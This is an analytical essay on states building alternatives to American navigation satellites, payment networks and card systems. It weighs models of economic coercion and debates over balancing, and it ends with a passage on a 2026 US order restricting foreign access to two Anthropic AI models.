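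Russia had meanwhile become dependent on foreign electronics. Chips in orbit must withstand radiation that would ruin ordinary ones, and Russian industry made few that were good enough, so the first GLONASS-K satellites relied heavily on imports. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and Europe restricted the sale of such parts. Russian engineers had to redesign the satellites, production slowed, and Russia kept older satellites in service well past their design life. The embargo on parts for the MC-21 had a similar effect, but satellites already in orbit kept working, which gave Russia some time.

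Launches picked up in 2026. *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk* (Podvig, 2026) reports a probable GLONASS-K launch on 24 August, the first of that type for almost a year. *Glonass satellite in orbit* (Podvig, 2026) reports that two more GLONASS satellites probably followed by 7 November. Three new satellites a year would be enough to maintain the system if each lasted ten years, but Russia also has a backlog of old satellites to replace. The head of the Russian space agency says the typical error will fall from 8 metres to 2.8 metres in 2027 (Калинина, 2026, *Система ГЛОНАСС скоро будет определять местоположение с точностью до 2,8 м*), though Russian officials have missed such dates before.

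China also has to pay to replace aging satellites, but it has more money than Russia to do so. The BeiDou-2 satellites in orbit by 2012 had a design life of eight years. SatNews' *China set to build next-generation BeiDou system* (2024) reports that China plans to launch three test satellites for a new generation in about 2027, start deployment in about 2029 and finish by 2035. The earliest BeiDou-3 satellites will be about 18 years old by then. China Daily's *Beidou to go global with new satellites* (2026) reports that the new satellites will keep time more independently and resist interference better.

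## Why alternatives to SWIFT and the card companies spread slowly

A phone can use BeiDou or Galileo whether or not anyone else does, but a payment needs two parties on the same system. Rivals to SWIFT and the card companies therefore have to overcome the network effect, since a payment system with few users is of little use to new ones.

### Counting the connections

In a network of *N* banks, each bank can exchange messages with *N* − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

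N(N − 1)/2

possible connections. With 11,000 institutions, SWIFT offered about 60 million pairs. It now links more than 11,500, which makes 66 million. CIPS, China's system for renminbi payments, would offer 1.4 million pairs with 1,700 participants. By the end of August 2026 it had 1,853, according to 新华网's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), or about 1.7 million pairs. SWIFT therefore has six times as many members but almost forty times as many pairs.

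These figures exaggerate SWIFT's lead, because most pairs of banks never have reason to pay each other. A savings bank in Bavaria and a rural lender in Peru can send the rare payment between them through correspondent banks. Large banks carry most of the traffic, so which banks join matters more than how many. If the traffic between two banks is proportional to the product of their sizes, a network whose members do a share *S* of the world's banking business covers *S*² of the traffic. If the largest tenth of SWIFT's members did 80 per cent of the business, a network of those banks alone would cover 64 per cent of the traffic with only 1 per cent of the pairs. Pairs among the other nine tenths of the members would make up 81 per cent of all pairs but carry 4 per cent of the traffic.

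It is also unclear which banks to count. 新华网 reports that nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions make payments through CIPS, most of them presumably through a participant. Counting all of them would give 14 million pairs of banks instead of 1.7 million.

A bank can also join a second network without leaving the first. It doesn't have to find CIPS better than SWIFT, only worth the trouble of connecting. But secondary sanctions can make even that too expensive. A bank that cares only about profit will join if

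v > c + r × D

Here *v* is the yearly profit from payments that the new network makes possible, *c* is the yearly cost of connecting to it, *r* is the chance that the United States punishes the bank for joining, and *D* is what the bank would lose without its dollar accounts. If *v* is $5 million, *c* is $1 million and *D* is $2 billion, a 0.2 per cent chance of punishment is enough to keep the bank out. Large international banks would contribute most to a new network, but they have the largest *D*.

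### Russia's messages and cards

Russia's central bank began work on SPFS, its messaging network, in 2014. The early version ran only during working hours on weekdays and limited messages to 20 kilobytes. SWIFT worked better and reached far more banks, so Russian banks had little reason to switch, and in 2020 SPFS carried only about a fifth of their domestic messages. Since October 2023, the central bank has required banks in Russia to use Russian channels for transfers inside the country.

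Russia's central bank could not order foreign banks to join SPFS, its alternative to SWIFT. In early 2024 it reported that SPFS had roughly 550 users, of which 159 were foreign, spread across 20 countries. It had stopped publishing their names in 2022 to protect them from sanctions, so outsiders can't tell whether the foreign users are major banks or small lenders and subsidiaries of Russian banks. In June 2024 the EU banned EU banks operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. That November the US Treasury warned that it could impose sanctions on any foreign bank that joined. The number of foreign users still rose to roughly 180 by the end of the year, but a bank that does much business in dollars or euros now has a strong reason to stay away.

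The Mir card followed a similar course. A new card needs both customers and shops, and neither group wants to adopt it first, so Russia used the law to bring in both. The first Mir cards appeared in December 2015. A 2017 law required banks to pay public employees' wages and state pensions into accounts with Mir cards, and larger shops had to accept them. But Mir still accounted for only about a quarter of Russian card payments in 2021, because people could keep a Visa or Mastercard as well. Its share passed half in 2023, after both American companies had left. The mandates gave Russia a working card before it needed one, but the departure of Visa and Mastercard did more to get people to use it.

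Abroad, the Russian payment card Mir did best where Russians went on holiday. Turkey expected about five million Russian visitors in 2022, and five of its banks accepted the card. On 15 September the United States sanctioned the head of the company that runs Mir and warned foreign banks against new or wider agreements with it. Within about two weeks all five Turkish banks had stopped accepting the card, although the Turkish government wanted the tourists' money and had not joined the sanctions. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned the company itself, and most banks in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan soon stopped accepting Mir too. The card still works in a few places, such as Belarus and Cuba.

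### What CIPS settles

CIPS is closer to the American systems that settle dollar payments than to SWIFT. Suppose a Thai importer owes a Chinese supplier one million yuan, and the importer's bank is an indirect participant, meaning that it reaches CIPS through another bank:

1. The Thai bank instructs a direct participant, such as a Chinese bank's branch in Bangkok, to pay. It will often send this instruction by SWIFT.
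2. The direct participant deducts the money from the Thai bank's account and sends a payment order to CIPS.
3. CIPS moves one million yuan from the direct participant's account to that of the supplier's bank, which settles the payment.
4. The supplier's bank credits the supplier.

Money sent through China's CIPS never passes through New York, but the first payment instruction may still go through SWIFT, which is based in Belgium. A widely repeated estimate from the early 2020s is that about 80 per cent of CIPS payments involved a SWIFT message. Direct participants can use CIPS's own messaging instead, so their number is a better guide than the total to how far China could manage without SWIFT. In August 2026 there were 211 direct participants and 1,642 indirect ones. Most direct participants have been Chinese banks or their foreign branches, though South Africa's Standard Bank and a few other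 foreign banks agreed to join them in 2025.

The value of payments through CIPS rose from 80 trillion yuan in 2021 to 175 trillion (about $24 trillion) in 2024. The 2024 total comes to just under $100 billion per working day, compared with nearly $2 trillion for CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments. CIPS handled 8.2 million payments in 2024, averaging about $3 million each, so it mostly serves banks and large companies.

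### Why the renminbi limits CIPS

A payment system can't be used much more widely than the currency it handles. The renminbi accounted for about 3 per cent of the value of payments on SWIFT in 2025. That figure excludes payments that use only CIPS for messaging, but the renminbi also makes up only about 2 per cent of the world's official reserves. China itself uses the renminbi far more, and now settles about half of its cross-border payments in it.

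China's capital controls, its limits on moving money in and out of the country, explain much of the slow spread of yuan payments. An oil exporter that earns 10 billion yuan but buys only 4 billion yuan of Chinese machinery has to find a use for the other 6 billion. It can hold deposits in Hong Kong or buy certain Chinese bonds, but it has fewer choices than it would with dollars, and the Chinese government could make it harder to take the money out. Russia had a worse version of this problem with India, which paid for Russian oil partly in rupees. In May 2023 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that billions of rupees had piled up in Indian banks and that Russia couldn't use them.

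China could make its currency more attractive by lifting its capital controls. But it lost about $1 trillion of reserves between 2014 and early 2017 as money left the country, and the controls help it manage the exchange rate. It has so far preferred control over the exchange rate to a bigger role for the renminbi, and better software for CIPS, its cross-border payment system, would not change that.

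Settling in renminbi doesn't remove the threat of secondary sanctions. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's war industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, even in renminbi, to protect their dollar accounts.

One way around the problem is to use a bank that has little dollar business to lose. China did this with the Bank of Kunlun, which handled trade with Iran and came under American sanctions in 2012. Kunlun then had little dollar business left to protect, so its *D* was close to zero and it could go on serving Iran. Such a bank can keep essential trade going, but its customers can't use it to pay anyone who is afraid of dealing with it.

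### UnionPay and mBridge

China's card network, UnionPay, was founded in 2002. For years China let no foreign company process card payments in renminbi between its residents and shops, and the World Trade Organization ruled against parts of this policy in 2012. By then UnionPay had the whole of a huge market, and it is now the world's largest card network by value of payments. Shops in more than 180 countries and regions accept it, mainly to sell to Chinese travellers. Russia's Mir has fewer customers who travel, so shops abroad seldom had the same reason to accept it.

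After Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in 2022, several Russian banks turned to UnionPay, a Chinese card company, but it reportedly refused to work with banks under sanctions. UnionPay feared the same penalties, so its cards were no substitute for American ones at those banks.

Chinese payment companies are also linking existing services. Tencent's payment company has helped connect nearly 50 foreign electronic wallets to a common system for QR codes, 新华网 reports, so visitors can pay Chinese shops with the app they use at home. This brings shops new customers without anyone having to join a new network.

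mBridge would remove correspondent banks altogether. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, began the project in 2021 with the central banks of China, Hong Kong, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Each central bank issues a digital form of its currency on a shared ledger. A Thai bank can then exchange digital baht for digital renminbi with a Chinese bank in one step, so that neither risks paying and getting nothing back. Saudi Arabia joined in 2024. The Bank for International Settlements left that October, saying that the project was mature and denying any political reason.

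By late 2025 mBridge had reportedly handled about $55 billion, roughly 95 per cent of it in digital renminbi. CIPS handles that much in less than a working day. mBridge's technology makes payments faster and could hide them from American banks, but it doesn't make renminbi more attractive to hold.

### INSTEX and the firms that stayed away

France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX in January 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran after the United States left the nuclear agreement. The company, registered in Paris with a counterpart in Tehran, was meant to settle trades without sending money between Europe and Iran. For example, a German company might sell €500,000 of medicine to an Iranian hospital while a French company bought €500,000 of Iranian pistachios. The French buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and the hospital would pay the pistachio exporter through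 the counterpart in Tehran.

This arrangement can cover Iran's purchases from Europe only up to the value of its sales there. If Iran bought €500,000 of medicine but sold only €100,000 of pistachios, €400,000 of the German company's bill would remain unpaid. Iran's main export was oil, which American sanctions had largely kept out of Europe and which INSTEX did not handle. INSTEX began with food and medical goods, which American law already exempted from the sanctions.

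European companies stayed away mainly because they had so much more business in America than in Iran. In May 2018, before it gave up a gas project in Iran, the French oil company Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. That August the EU made it illegal for European companies to obey the American sanctions, but a possible fine at home mattered much less to them than losing the American market.

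The United States might have hesitated to sanction INSTEX because three allied governments owned it, but their ownership did not protect the medicine maker or its bank. Companies without American business were freer to use INSTEX, though they tended to be small and still needed a bank.

INSTEX completed only one transaction, a delivery of medical goods, in March 2020. Its owners, by then ten European states, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for repeatedly blocking further deals. Iran had complained that the scheme was of little use without oil revenue. Both complaints have some merit, but large European companies would have had no good reason to risk their American business even if Iran had cooperated.

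### Wero and the digital euro

Europe's newer projects handle payments within Europe, where governments can help more and companies risk less. The European Central Bank found that international card companies, chiefly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61 per cent of card payments in the euro area in 2022. Thirteen of the twenty euro countries had no national card network.

In 2020 a group of large banks founded the European Payments Initiative (EPI) to build a European card. Many left in early 2022 because they were unwilling to pay for it, and EPI gave up the card. It turned to a phone app called Wero, which moves money directly between bank accounts in seconds and needs no card network. Wero opened in 2024 with payments between friends and family, which didn't require any shops to accept it. It also absorbed national services such as France's Paylib, which gave it users from the start.

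Wero had about 59 million users by September 2026, by EPI's count (Hesse (2026), *HiPay setzt auf Wero und will Zahlungen in Europa vereinfachen*), and 18 banks and payment companies backed it. The count doesn't measure how many of those users pay shops with it. Shops are joining gradually. The German drugstore chain dm added Wero to its online shop in August (Albu (2026), *dm integrates Wero payment method via Nexi Germany*). Adyen, which processes payments for many online retailers, has been testing it with selected shops since September and is rolling it out in stages (Hesse (2026), *Wero bekommt prominente Unterstützung im Onlinehandel*). Wero has barely begun in physical shops. EPI demonstrated QR code payments in September and plans a wider introduction from 2027 (Hesse (2026), *Wero plant den nächsten Schritt beim Bezahlen in Europa*).

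In September EPI, which runs Wero, and the operators of four other services, from Italy, Spain, Portugal and the Nordic countries, founded a company in Madrid to link their systems. Together the five services have 130 million users in 13 countries (Hesse (2026), *Wero wird Teil eines riesigen europäischen Bezahlnetzes*). Once the links work, Wero users will be able to pay more than twice as many people, without anyone having to change apps. This comes closest to what made Galileo easy to adopt.

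The ECB would issue the digital euro for use in shops, online and between individuals. The European Parliament's *Digital euro* (2026) lists reducing reliance on providers outside the EU among the project's aims, and BNN Bloomberg's *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) specifically mentions American credit cards. Under the draft law, the digital euro would be legal tender, so most shops that take electronic payments would have to accept it. Russia also required shops to accept Mir, whereas Wero has to persuade each shop to take it.

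The digital euro law has moved slowly. The European Commission proposed it in 2023, and Parliament voted in July 2026 to open negotiations with the member governments (Bonini, *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'*, 2026). In November, an ECB official was still citing a pledge from Brussels to agree the law by the end of the year (Euronews, *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says*, 2026). Eight days later, a round of talks ended without a deal.

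They disagreed over people under foreign sanctions that the EU does not recognise, according to Coinlabs' *Euro digitale, l'UE rinvia l'accordo sulle regole* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a report by the Italian news agency ANSA. The leading example was judges of the International Criminal Court under US sanctions. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said in 2025 that he could no longer use American cards or many online services, even in Europe. If the digital euro can't serve him, it offers little protection against American pressure. But ordinary banks would distribute it, and a bank that served him would face the same risk to its dollar business as a bank that joins SPFS.

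The digital euro law was still a draft on 3 December, and The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) described the ECB's plans for a trial in the second half of 2027. Central bank staff will spend a test version that is not legal tender, with help from 36 payment companies. The ECB hopes to issue the digital euro in 2029 if the law passes in time.

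Some banks would prefer that the digital euro never be introduced. Leading Austrian banks joined Wero in June 2026, and *Erfolg für Wero* (Bachner, 2026) describes the app as positioned as an alternative to the digital euro. Banks own Wero and can earn fees from it, whereas customers might move deposits out of their banks and into digital euros. Europe may end up with both, but the competition gives banks a reason to support Wero and resist the digital euro.

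### A model of coercion and fragmentation

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model the choice between a leader's payment system and a home-grown one. In each country, financial firms combine a global service from the leader, *g*, with a home alternative, *h*. Their output is

y = (A_g × g^σ + A_h × h^σ)^(β/σ)

where σ governs how easily one service can replace the other and β makes returns diminish as firms grow. The network effect is in A_g and A_h, the productivity of each service. A_g rises as firms in all countries use the leader's service more, but A_h rises only with use at home. No single firm takes account of the benefit its own use brings to others.

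Events follow a fixed order. First, each government taxes or subsidises its own firms' use of the two services. Then the leader makes each foreign firm an offer: pay a sum *T*, and change which services you use, or lose access to *g*. Finally the firms accept or refuse, and produce. A firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀

where *V* is its profit with access to the leader's service and V₀ its profit without. The leader therefore demands *T* = *V* − V₀. In practice *T* may be a political concession rather than money. The leader's power is the gap between *V* and V₀, and it can widen the gap by making its own service more useful or by keeping the home alternative weak.

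The other governments anticipate that the leader will take everything above V₀, so each can help its firms only by raising V₀. Any use of the leader's service takes business away from the home alternative and makes it less productive, which lowers V₀. In the basic model, each government therefore does best to stop its firms using the leader's service altogether. The table shows the resulting policies, where ξ measures the strength of each service's network effect. For example, if ξ is 0.25, the best subsidy is 20 per cent of the price.

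| Who sets policy | Leader's service | Home alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for the whole world | Subsidy of ξ_g/(1 + ξ_g) of the price | Subsidy of ξ_h/(1 + ξ_h) of the price |
| Separate governments, no coercion | No tax or subsidy | The same subsidy |
| Separate governments, expecting coercion | A tax so high that nobody uses it | The same subsidy |

An example with invented numbers shows why every country may end up worse off. Each country's firms earn 100 if everyone uses the leader's service. Firms earn 70 in a country that loses access after neglecting its own system, and 80 in one that built up its own system in advance.

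| Situation | Firms earn | Leader takes | Country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared system, no coercion | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Shared system, leader takes all it can | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Every country uses its own system | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Shared system, leader takes only a tenth | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Each country builds its own system because that leaves it with 80 rather than 70, and the leader gets nothing. If the leader could bind itself to take only a tenth, every country would keep 90 and the leader would collect 10 from each. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a leader can gain from international rules even if they restrain only the leader. Countries have to believe the promise, because once they have let their own systems decline, the leader is tempted to take 30.

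Countries that leave also make the shared system less valuable to those that stay. If half of them leave and its value to each remaining country falls to 88, a country that gives up a tenth of that keeps 79.2. This is less than the 80 it would get by leaving, so it leaves too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

### How a small alternative can reduce power

Complete separation is an extreme result, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge, and their more general model predicts only a tendency towards it. They also estimate how much power the United States and China have, using trade data for 2019. If a leader controls a share ω of a country's foreign supply of some service and withdraws it, the effective price of the foreign supply rises by a factor of

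(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(s − 1))

where *s* measures how easily buyers can switch between foreign suppliers. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for finance and 6 for other goods and services. With those values, the formula gives these price increases:

| Share the leader controls | Finance | Other goods and services |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 1.6 times |
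| 99% | 366 times | 2.5 times |

The United States and its allies supply more than 80 or 90 per cent of many countries' imported financial services. If that share fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the damage from a cutoff would fall by more than half on this measure, and the new supplier, with its small share, would gain little power of its own. A country this dependent may therefore become much safer by moving a small part of its business. The figures for finance are not forecasts of bank fees, because the formula leaves out a country's option of turning to its own banks.

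The size of this effect depends on *s*, which economists know only roughly. If *s* for finance were 3 instead of 1.78, a fall from 90 to 80 per cent would reduce the price increase only from 3.2 times to 2.2 times.

### The model and the record

The model in *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) has a single leader, and in its basic version all other countries are alike. It takes the leader's position as given and, as the paper notes, does not address where in the trade network that power comes from. Governments choose their protection in advance and can't change it once the threats begin, which is realistic for a payment system that takes years to build.

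Several of the model's predictions fit what has happened. In the model, the leading country discourages the use of domestic alternatives, and the United States did so when it threatened banks that joined SPFS or accepted Mir. The model also predicts that the leader's service holds back domestic ones, which fits the case of Mir, whose share of Russian card payments doubled after Visa and Mastercard left. And the countries that have tried hardest to build alternatives are mostly those with the most reason to expect coercion.

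INSTEX fits the model's account of coercion, in which the leader deals with firms one at a time and each firm considers only its own losses. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a leader may prefer this to pressuring governments because obeying may cost a single firm little compared with what its obedience is worth to the leader. Three European governments valued the nuclear agreement, but Total had no reason to risk $10 billion of American investments for it.

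The model fits other parts of the record badly. In it, the leader never asks for more than a firm will accept, so nobody refuses and nobody loses access. Iran and Russia did lose access, because the United States and Europe wanted policy changes that the Iranian and Russian governments would not make, however much their banks suffered. The model is better suited to bargaining between states that mostly get along than to conflicts over war or nuclear weapons.

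The world has not split into separate payment systems. Most countries have done little to leave SWIFT or the dollar, perhaps because they don't expect the United States to threaten them, or because it has usually taken much less than it could. Europe is paying for its own alternatives without restricting Visa and Mastercard, and this matches the model's policy for a world without coercion. China uses both CIPS and SWIFT. Since so few countries have gone far in protecting themselves, there is little evidence yet on whether they would go too far.

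The estimates probably overstate what a small alternative can do. They count China's banks as outside American control, so a country that moves a tenth of its business to them appears much safer. But large Chinese banks turned away Russian customers when the United States threatened the banks. A second supplier protects a country only if it keeps serving that country under pressure, and financial suppliers big enough to be useful usually have dollar accounts, which expose them to American pressure.

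## Whether these projects count as balancing against American power

A country with its own payment network is less vulnerable to American sanctions, but American banks and armed forces are as strong as before. Scholars disagree about whether such projects count as balancing, which usually means countering a stronger state's power. In 2005 and 2006, they were debating whether any country was still balancing against the United States.

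### What a project would have to do

A project counts as balancing if its sponsor built it to limit or escape another state's power and it could plausibly change what the two states can do to each other. A project that has the effect without the motive is ordinary competition, as when Japanese carmakers, whose aim was to sell cars, badly hurt Detroit.

A project doesn't have to succeed to count as balancing. Layne distinguishes balancing, an action a state takes, from a balance of power, a result that may take decades or never come.

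A country can also escape a leader's pressure without reducing the leader's power over others. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, a leader's power over a country depends on how much the country would lose if it were cut off. Suppose ten countries would each lose $30 billion if the leader cut them off, and one of them builds an alternative that lowers its own loss to $10 billion. That country has escaped most of the pressure, but the leader's total power, measured this way, has fallen only from $300 billion to $280 billion. To reduce the leader's power much further, the alternative must either be available to the other nine countries or interfere with the leader's own weapons or sanctions.

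### The dispute over soft balancing

Pape and Paul argued that states were already resisting the United States without arms races or alliances. Paul defined soft balancing as "tacit balancing short of formal alliances", carried out through limited arms build-ups, occasional joint exercises or cooperation in institutions. He thought it could turn into hard balancing if the stronger state became more threatening.

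Layne's leash-slipping is narrower, since it concerns only armed forces. He sees it partly as insurance against a dominant power that may not always be benign. His cases are Britain's attempt to lead a "third force" after 1945, Charles de Gaulle's plans for an independent Western Europe, and the EU's defence policy from 1999. Clement Attlee, who ordered the British atomic bomb as prime minister, later explained why, saying of the Americans, "We couldn't allow ourselves to be wholly in their hands."

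Layne also mentions economic prebalancing, in which a state puts off an arms build-up until it has closed the economic and technological gap. He thinks China was doing this, and the C919 airliner would be a better example of prebalancing than of leash-slipping.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, set a stricter standard. An action counts as balancing only if the state would not take it if the United States were less powerful, and if the state expects it to reduce a threat to its own security. They examined the four cases that advocates of soft balancing cited most: Russia's partnerships with China and India, its nuclear cooperation with Iran, EU defence cooperation, and opposition to the Iraq war. In all four, they found that economic interests, regional security, domestic politics or disagreement over policy explained what states did. The EU, for instance, was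 planning a force of 60,000 suited to crises like those in the Balkans. Its members worried that the United States might not intervene in the next such crisis, and they were cutting their total defence spending.

According to Layne's summary of their argument, Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander thought the other major powers were able to balance against the United States but had no reason to, because it directed its hostility at terrorists and at states such as Iran and North Korea. That still describes most of Europe's experience fairly well, but no longer Russia's or China's, now that both face American sanctions and export controls.

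Neither Layne nor Brooks and Wohlforth discuss Galileo, Airbus or BeiDou. Layne comes closest when he lists an integrated European defence industry among the EU's efforts, and none of Brooks and Wohlforth's four cases is about replacing an American technology. Their definitions and tests can still be applied to these projects.

### Ordinary reasons for building an alternative

Sponsors of most of these projects also had motives largely unrelated to American power. For each motive, the table describes how a sponsor would probably behave if that motive dominated, with one example from the record that fits and one that doesn't.

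| Main motive | Expected behaviour | Fits | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial profit | Stop when buyers or investors stay away | Britain left Airbus in 1969 | The EU paid for Galileo after private investors refused |
| Prestige | Favour the most visible achievements | China put human spaceflight ahead of BeiDou | Russia spent years replacing hidden parts of the MC-21 |
| Technical need | Settle for improving the American product | EGNOS corrects GPS signals | Europe built Galileo as well |
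| Bureaucratic interest | Carry on after the original reason has gone | Galileo continued after the United States stopped blurring GPS | INSTEX's owners closed it |
| Balancing | Give up other things to limit American power | China paid for BeiDou although GPS was free | Europe moved Galileo's encrypted signal to suit the Pentagon |

Scholars disagree about Galileo, which appears in four of the five rows. In the literature that Gleason reviews, Johan Lembke found that Germany, Britain and the Netherlands supported Galileo mainly for commercial reasons, while France, Italy and Spain stressed strategy. Kazuto Suzuki wrote that one early aim was to press the United States to stop deliberately making GPS less accurate. When it stopped in 2000, governments lost a major reason for Galileo, but the programme already had its own momentum in the EU and ESA. GPS also drew technical complaints because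 it did not promptly warn users of a faulty signal, which mattered a great deal for landing aircraft.

### Gleason's study of Galileo

In his doctoral dissertation, Gleason tried to establish which motives mattered most in four decisions. He sorted the motives into three groups named after schools of thought in international relations. Realist motives concern power and military security. Liberal motives concern cooperation, efficiency, trade and public services. Ideational motives concern identity, pride and prestige.

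His main indicators included whether soldiers, civil servants or companies started the project, paid for it and could veto its design. Others were plans to put Galileo receivers in weapons, controls on exporting the technology, and statements by ministers and officials. He gave little weight to the words "autonomy" and "strategic", which European politicians used constantly. He reasoned that realists and liberals both assume states are autonomous, and that the Pentagon alone listed 28 uses of "strategic".

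| Decision | Heaviest motives, in Gleason's judgement | Main evidence | Evidence the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: define the system | Liberal | Civilian bodies led and paid; armed forces showed little interest | Much talk of European autonomy |
| 2002: develop it | Realist | Senior officers lobbied transport ministers; the EU was building a defence policy | The armed forces neither paid for Galileo nor controlled it |
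| 2004: make it compatible with GPS | Liberal | Europe gave up leverage over GPS for shared benefits | Every NATO member except France had backed the alliance's use of the GPS military signal |
| 2007: pay for it with public money | Realist | Governments went ahead after the commercial case collapsed | Civilians still ran it; prestige had become more important |

Transport ministers declined three times in 2000 and 2001 to approve Galileo's development, mostly because Britain and Germany wanted private money first, before approving it in 2002. In February 2002 the head of the French general staff's space bureau said that officers from several countries had begun an "arm-twisting campaign" aimed at the ministers. Germany dropped its objections within weeks, and Britain gave way because it could no longer block the vote. Gleason could not establish why Germany changed its mind, which is a serious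 gap because that change decided the outcome.

Gleason concluded that Galileo survived because its supporters found new reasons for it whenever the old ones stopped working. The record supports that conclusion quite well, but his finding that realist motives dominated in 2002 and 2007 is less secure. Civilians started, funded and managed Galileo throughout, so his strongest indicators barely changed between the four decisions. He based the realist finding on speeches, lobbying and the argument that a purely commercial project would have died. But a project can also survive without a business case because cancelling it would embarrass the EU, or because contractors and officials want it to continue. Gleason considered prestige and found too little evidence that it was decisive.

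A state can also act from realist motives without aiming to resist America. Gleason cites China's test of an anti-satellite weapon and Russia's pressure on European energy supplies, both in 2007. If fear of China and Russia persuaded ministers to pay for Galileo, they were guarding against those threats while the United States was still an ally.

Gleason acknowledges that the weighing is subjective and that he took public statements largely at face value. He interviewed officials, but he couldn't read French, German or Italian documents or find out much about the private bargaining. He also concedes that his verdict for 1999 might have been different if he had counted "autonomy" as a realist motive. That choice matters here because the motive in question is the desire to be independent of an American system.

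### Chirac and the "vassals"

Jacques Chirac's warning that Europeans might become America's vassals is probably the best-known quotation in this debate. Chirac was talking about space budgets in general, although Lewis connects the warning with Galileo. At the fortieth anniversary of the French space agency, on 18 December 2001, he complained that the United States spent six times as much public money on space as Europe did, and called on the EU to respond (Agence Europe 2001). Dombey (2001) likewise wrote in the *Financial Times* that Chirac was warning about what would happen if Europe did not spend more on space.

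Chirac did call Galileo strategic in the same speech, and Gleason says he linked it to the EU's planned military force. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin also supported Galileo that week, according to SpaceNews' *CNES’ 40th Anniversary*. The two men were about to run against each other for president, and neither stood to gain by sounding softer on America. Gleason notes that France had justified founding its space agency in the 1960s with much the same argument.

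Chirac's speech is decent evidence that French leaders disliked depending on the United States, but poor evidence of why Europe built Galileo. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that leaders can use the language of balancing to win votes, help their industries or gain leverage in negotiations, while a government that is actually balancing may prefer to keep quiet. They suggest looking at whether a policy would have a real effect and what its sponsors gave up for it. By those criteria, the billions the EU later spent on Galileo and the concessions it made to Washington matter more than what Chirac said.

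### Four verdicts

Brooks and Wohlforth use a thought experiment that works well for these projects. They argue that if the United States cut its defence spending by two thirds, Russia would be just as eager to sell arms to China, so it can't be selling them to counter American power.

France and West Germany would have wanted Airbus just as much after such a cut, because Boeing and Douglas would still have dominated the market. The partners valued independence, but jobs and the future of their aircraft industries did more to save the project in 1969. Airbus gave airlines everywhere a second supplier, which weakened any American threat to withhold aircraft, but only partly. American export rules also cover foreign aircraft with enough American parts, and Iranian airlines ran into those rules when they ordered Russian Superjets. Airbus made Europe more independent, but it was an industrial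 project, and counting it as balancing would make the term too broad.

Russia's motive for SPFS, its bank messaging network, is much clearer, because Russia began work on it in response to the threat of losing SWIFT. That kind of threat has little to do with American defence spending. SPFS protects bank messages inside Russia but has changed little abroad, so Russia has only partly escaped the pressure. SPFS resembles leash-slipping in its purpose, though it is not a military capability.

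Galileo could have done more than end Europe's dependence on GPS, because the original plan for its encrypted signal overlapped with the American M-code. One EU official defended the overlap in 2002 by saying that without it "the Americans will be able to do whatever they want without any consultation". The overlap would have given Europe a say in how American forces fought, even in wars Europe had no part in, and that would have been balancing by almost any definition. In 2004 Europe gave up the overlap and got a system that worked well with GPS.

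Gleason found that European transport ministers sought China's partnership in Galileo because they wanted foreign money, so that they would need less from taxpayers. He found no sign that defence officials had any say in the negotiations, and ESA complained that nobody had consulted it. The partnership was therefore probably not the sort of cooperation Paul had in mind, even though two large powers were working together on a strategic technology without the United States.

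Galileo still gives Europe signals that the United States does not control, including an encrypted one that armed forces can use. This makes it a mild case of leash-slipping. It doesn't meet Brooks and Wohlforth's standard, because Europeans would depend on GPS even if the American armed forces shrank, and few Europeans saw the United States as a threat to their security.

BeiDou is the strongest candidate for balancing, specifically hard balancing. China wanted navigation that its missiles and ships could use in a war against the United States. If American forces were much weaker, China would have far less reason to fear losing GPS in a conflict over Taiwan. The long lobbying campaign for the project suggests that bureaucratic interest also played a part. China has published too little about its decisions for anyone to weigh these motives as Gleason did for Galileo.

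Brooks and Wohlforth argue that China's purchases of Russian arms reflect a concern with Taiwan that goes back to 1949, long before the United States became the only superpower. They might raise the same objection here. Their argument gives good reason to doubt that American dominance after the Cold War created China's motive, but a country that arms itself against American intervention is still countering American power, even if the dispute began before that dominance.

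BeiDou's effect on American power is also larger than Galileo's. The United States can no longer disable the navigation of Chinese weapons just by denying them GPS, and would have to jam or attack BeiDou as well. Pakistan's forces have reportedly switched to BeiDou's military signal. If so, the United States has lost that option against Pakistan too.

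## Attempts to end dependence on American AI

In June 2026, the United States issued an order that cut all its allies off from two American AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Both were frontier models, among the most capable in the world at the time. By contrast, no one has documented a case of the United States cutting an ally off from GPS.

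### The order of 12 June

Such a model runs on chips in large data centres, and users send it requests over the internet rather than receiving a copy. The developer can therefore withdraw it from all customers at once.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the government's letter at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter ordered it to suspend access to two models, with immediate effect, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. (American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.) Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports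 that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models rather than on chips.

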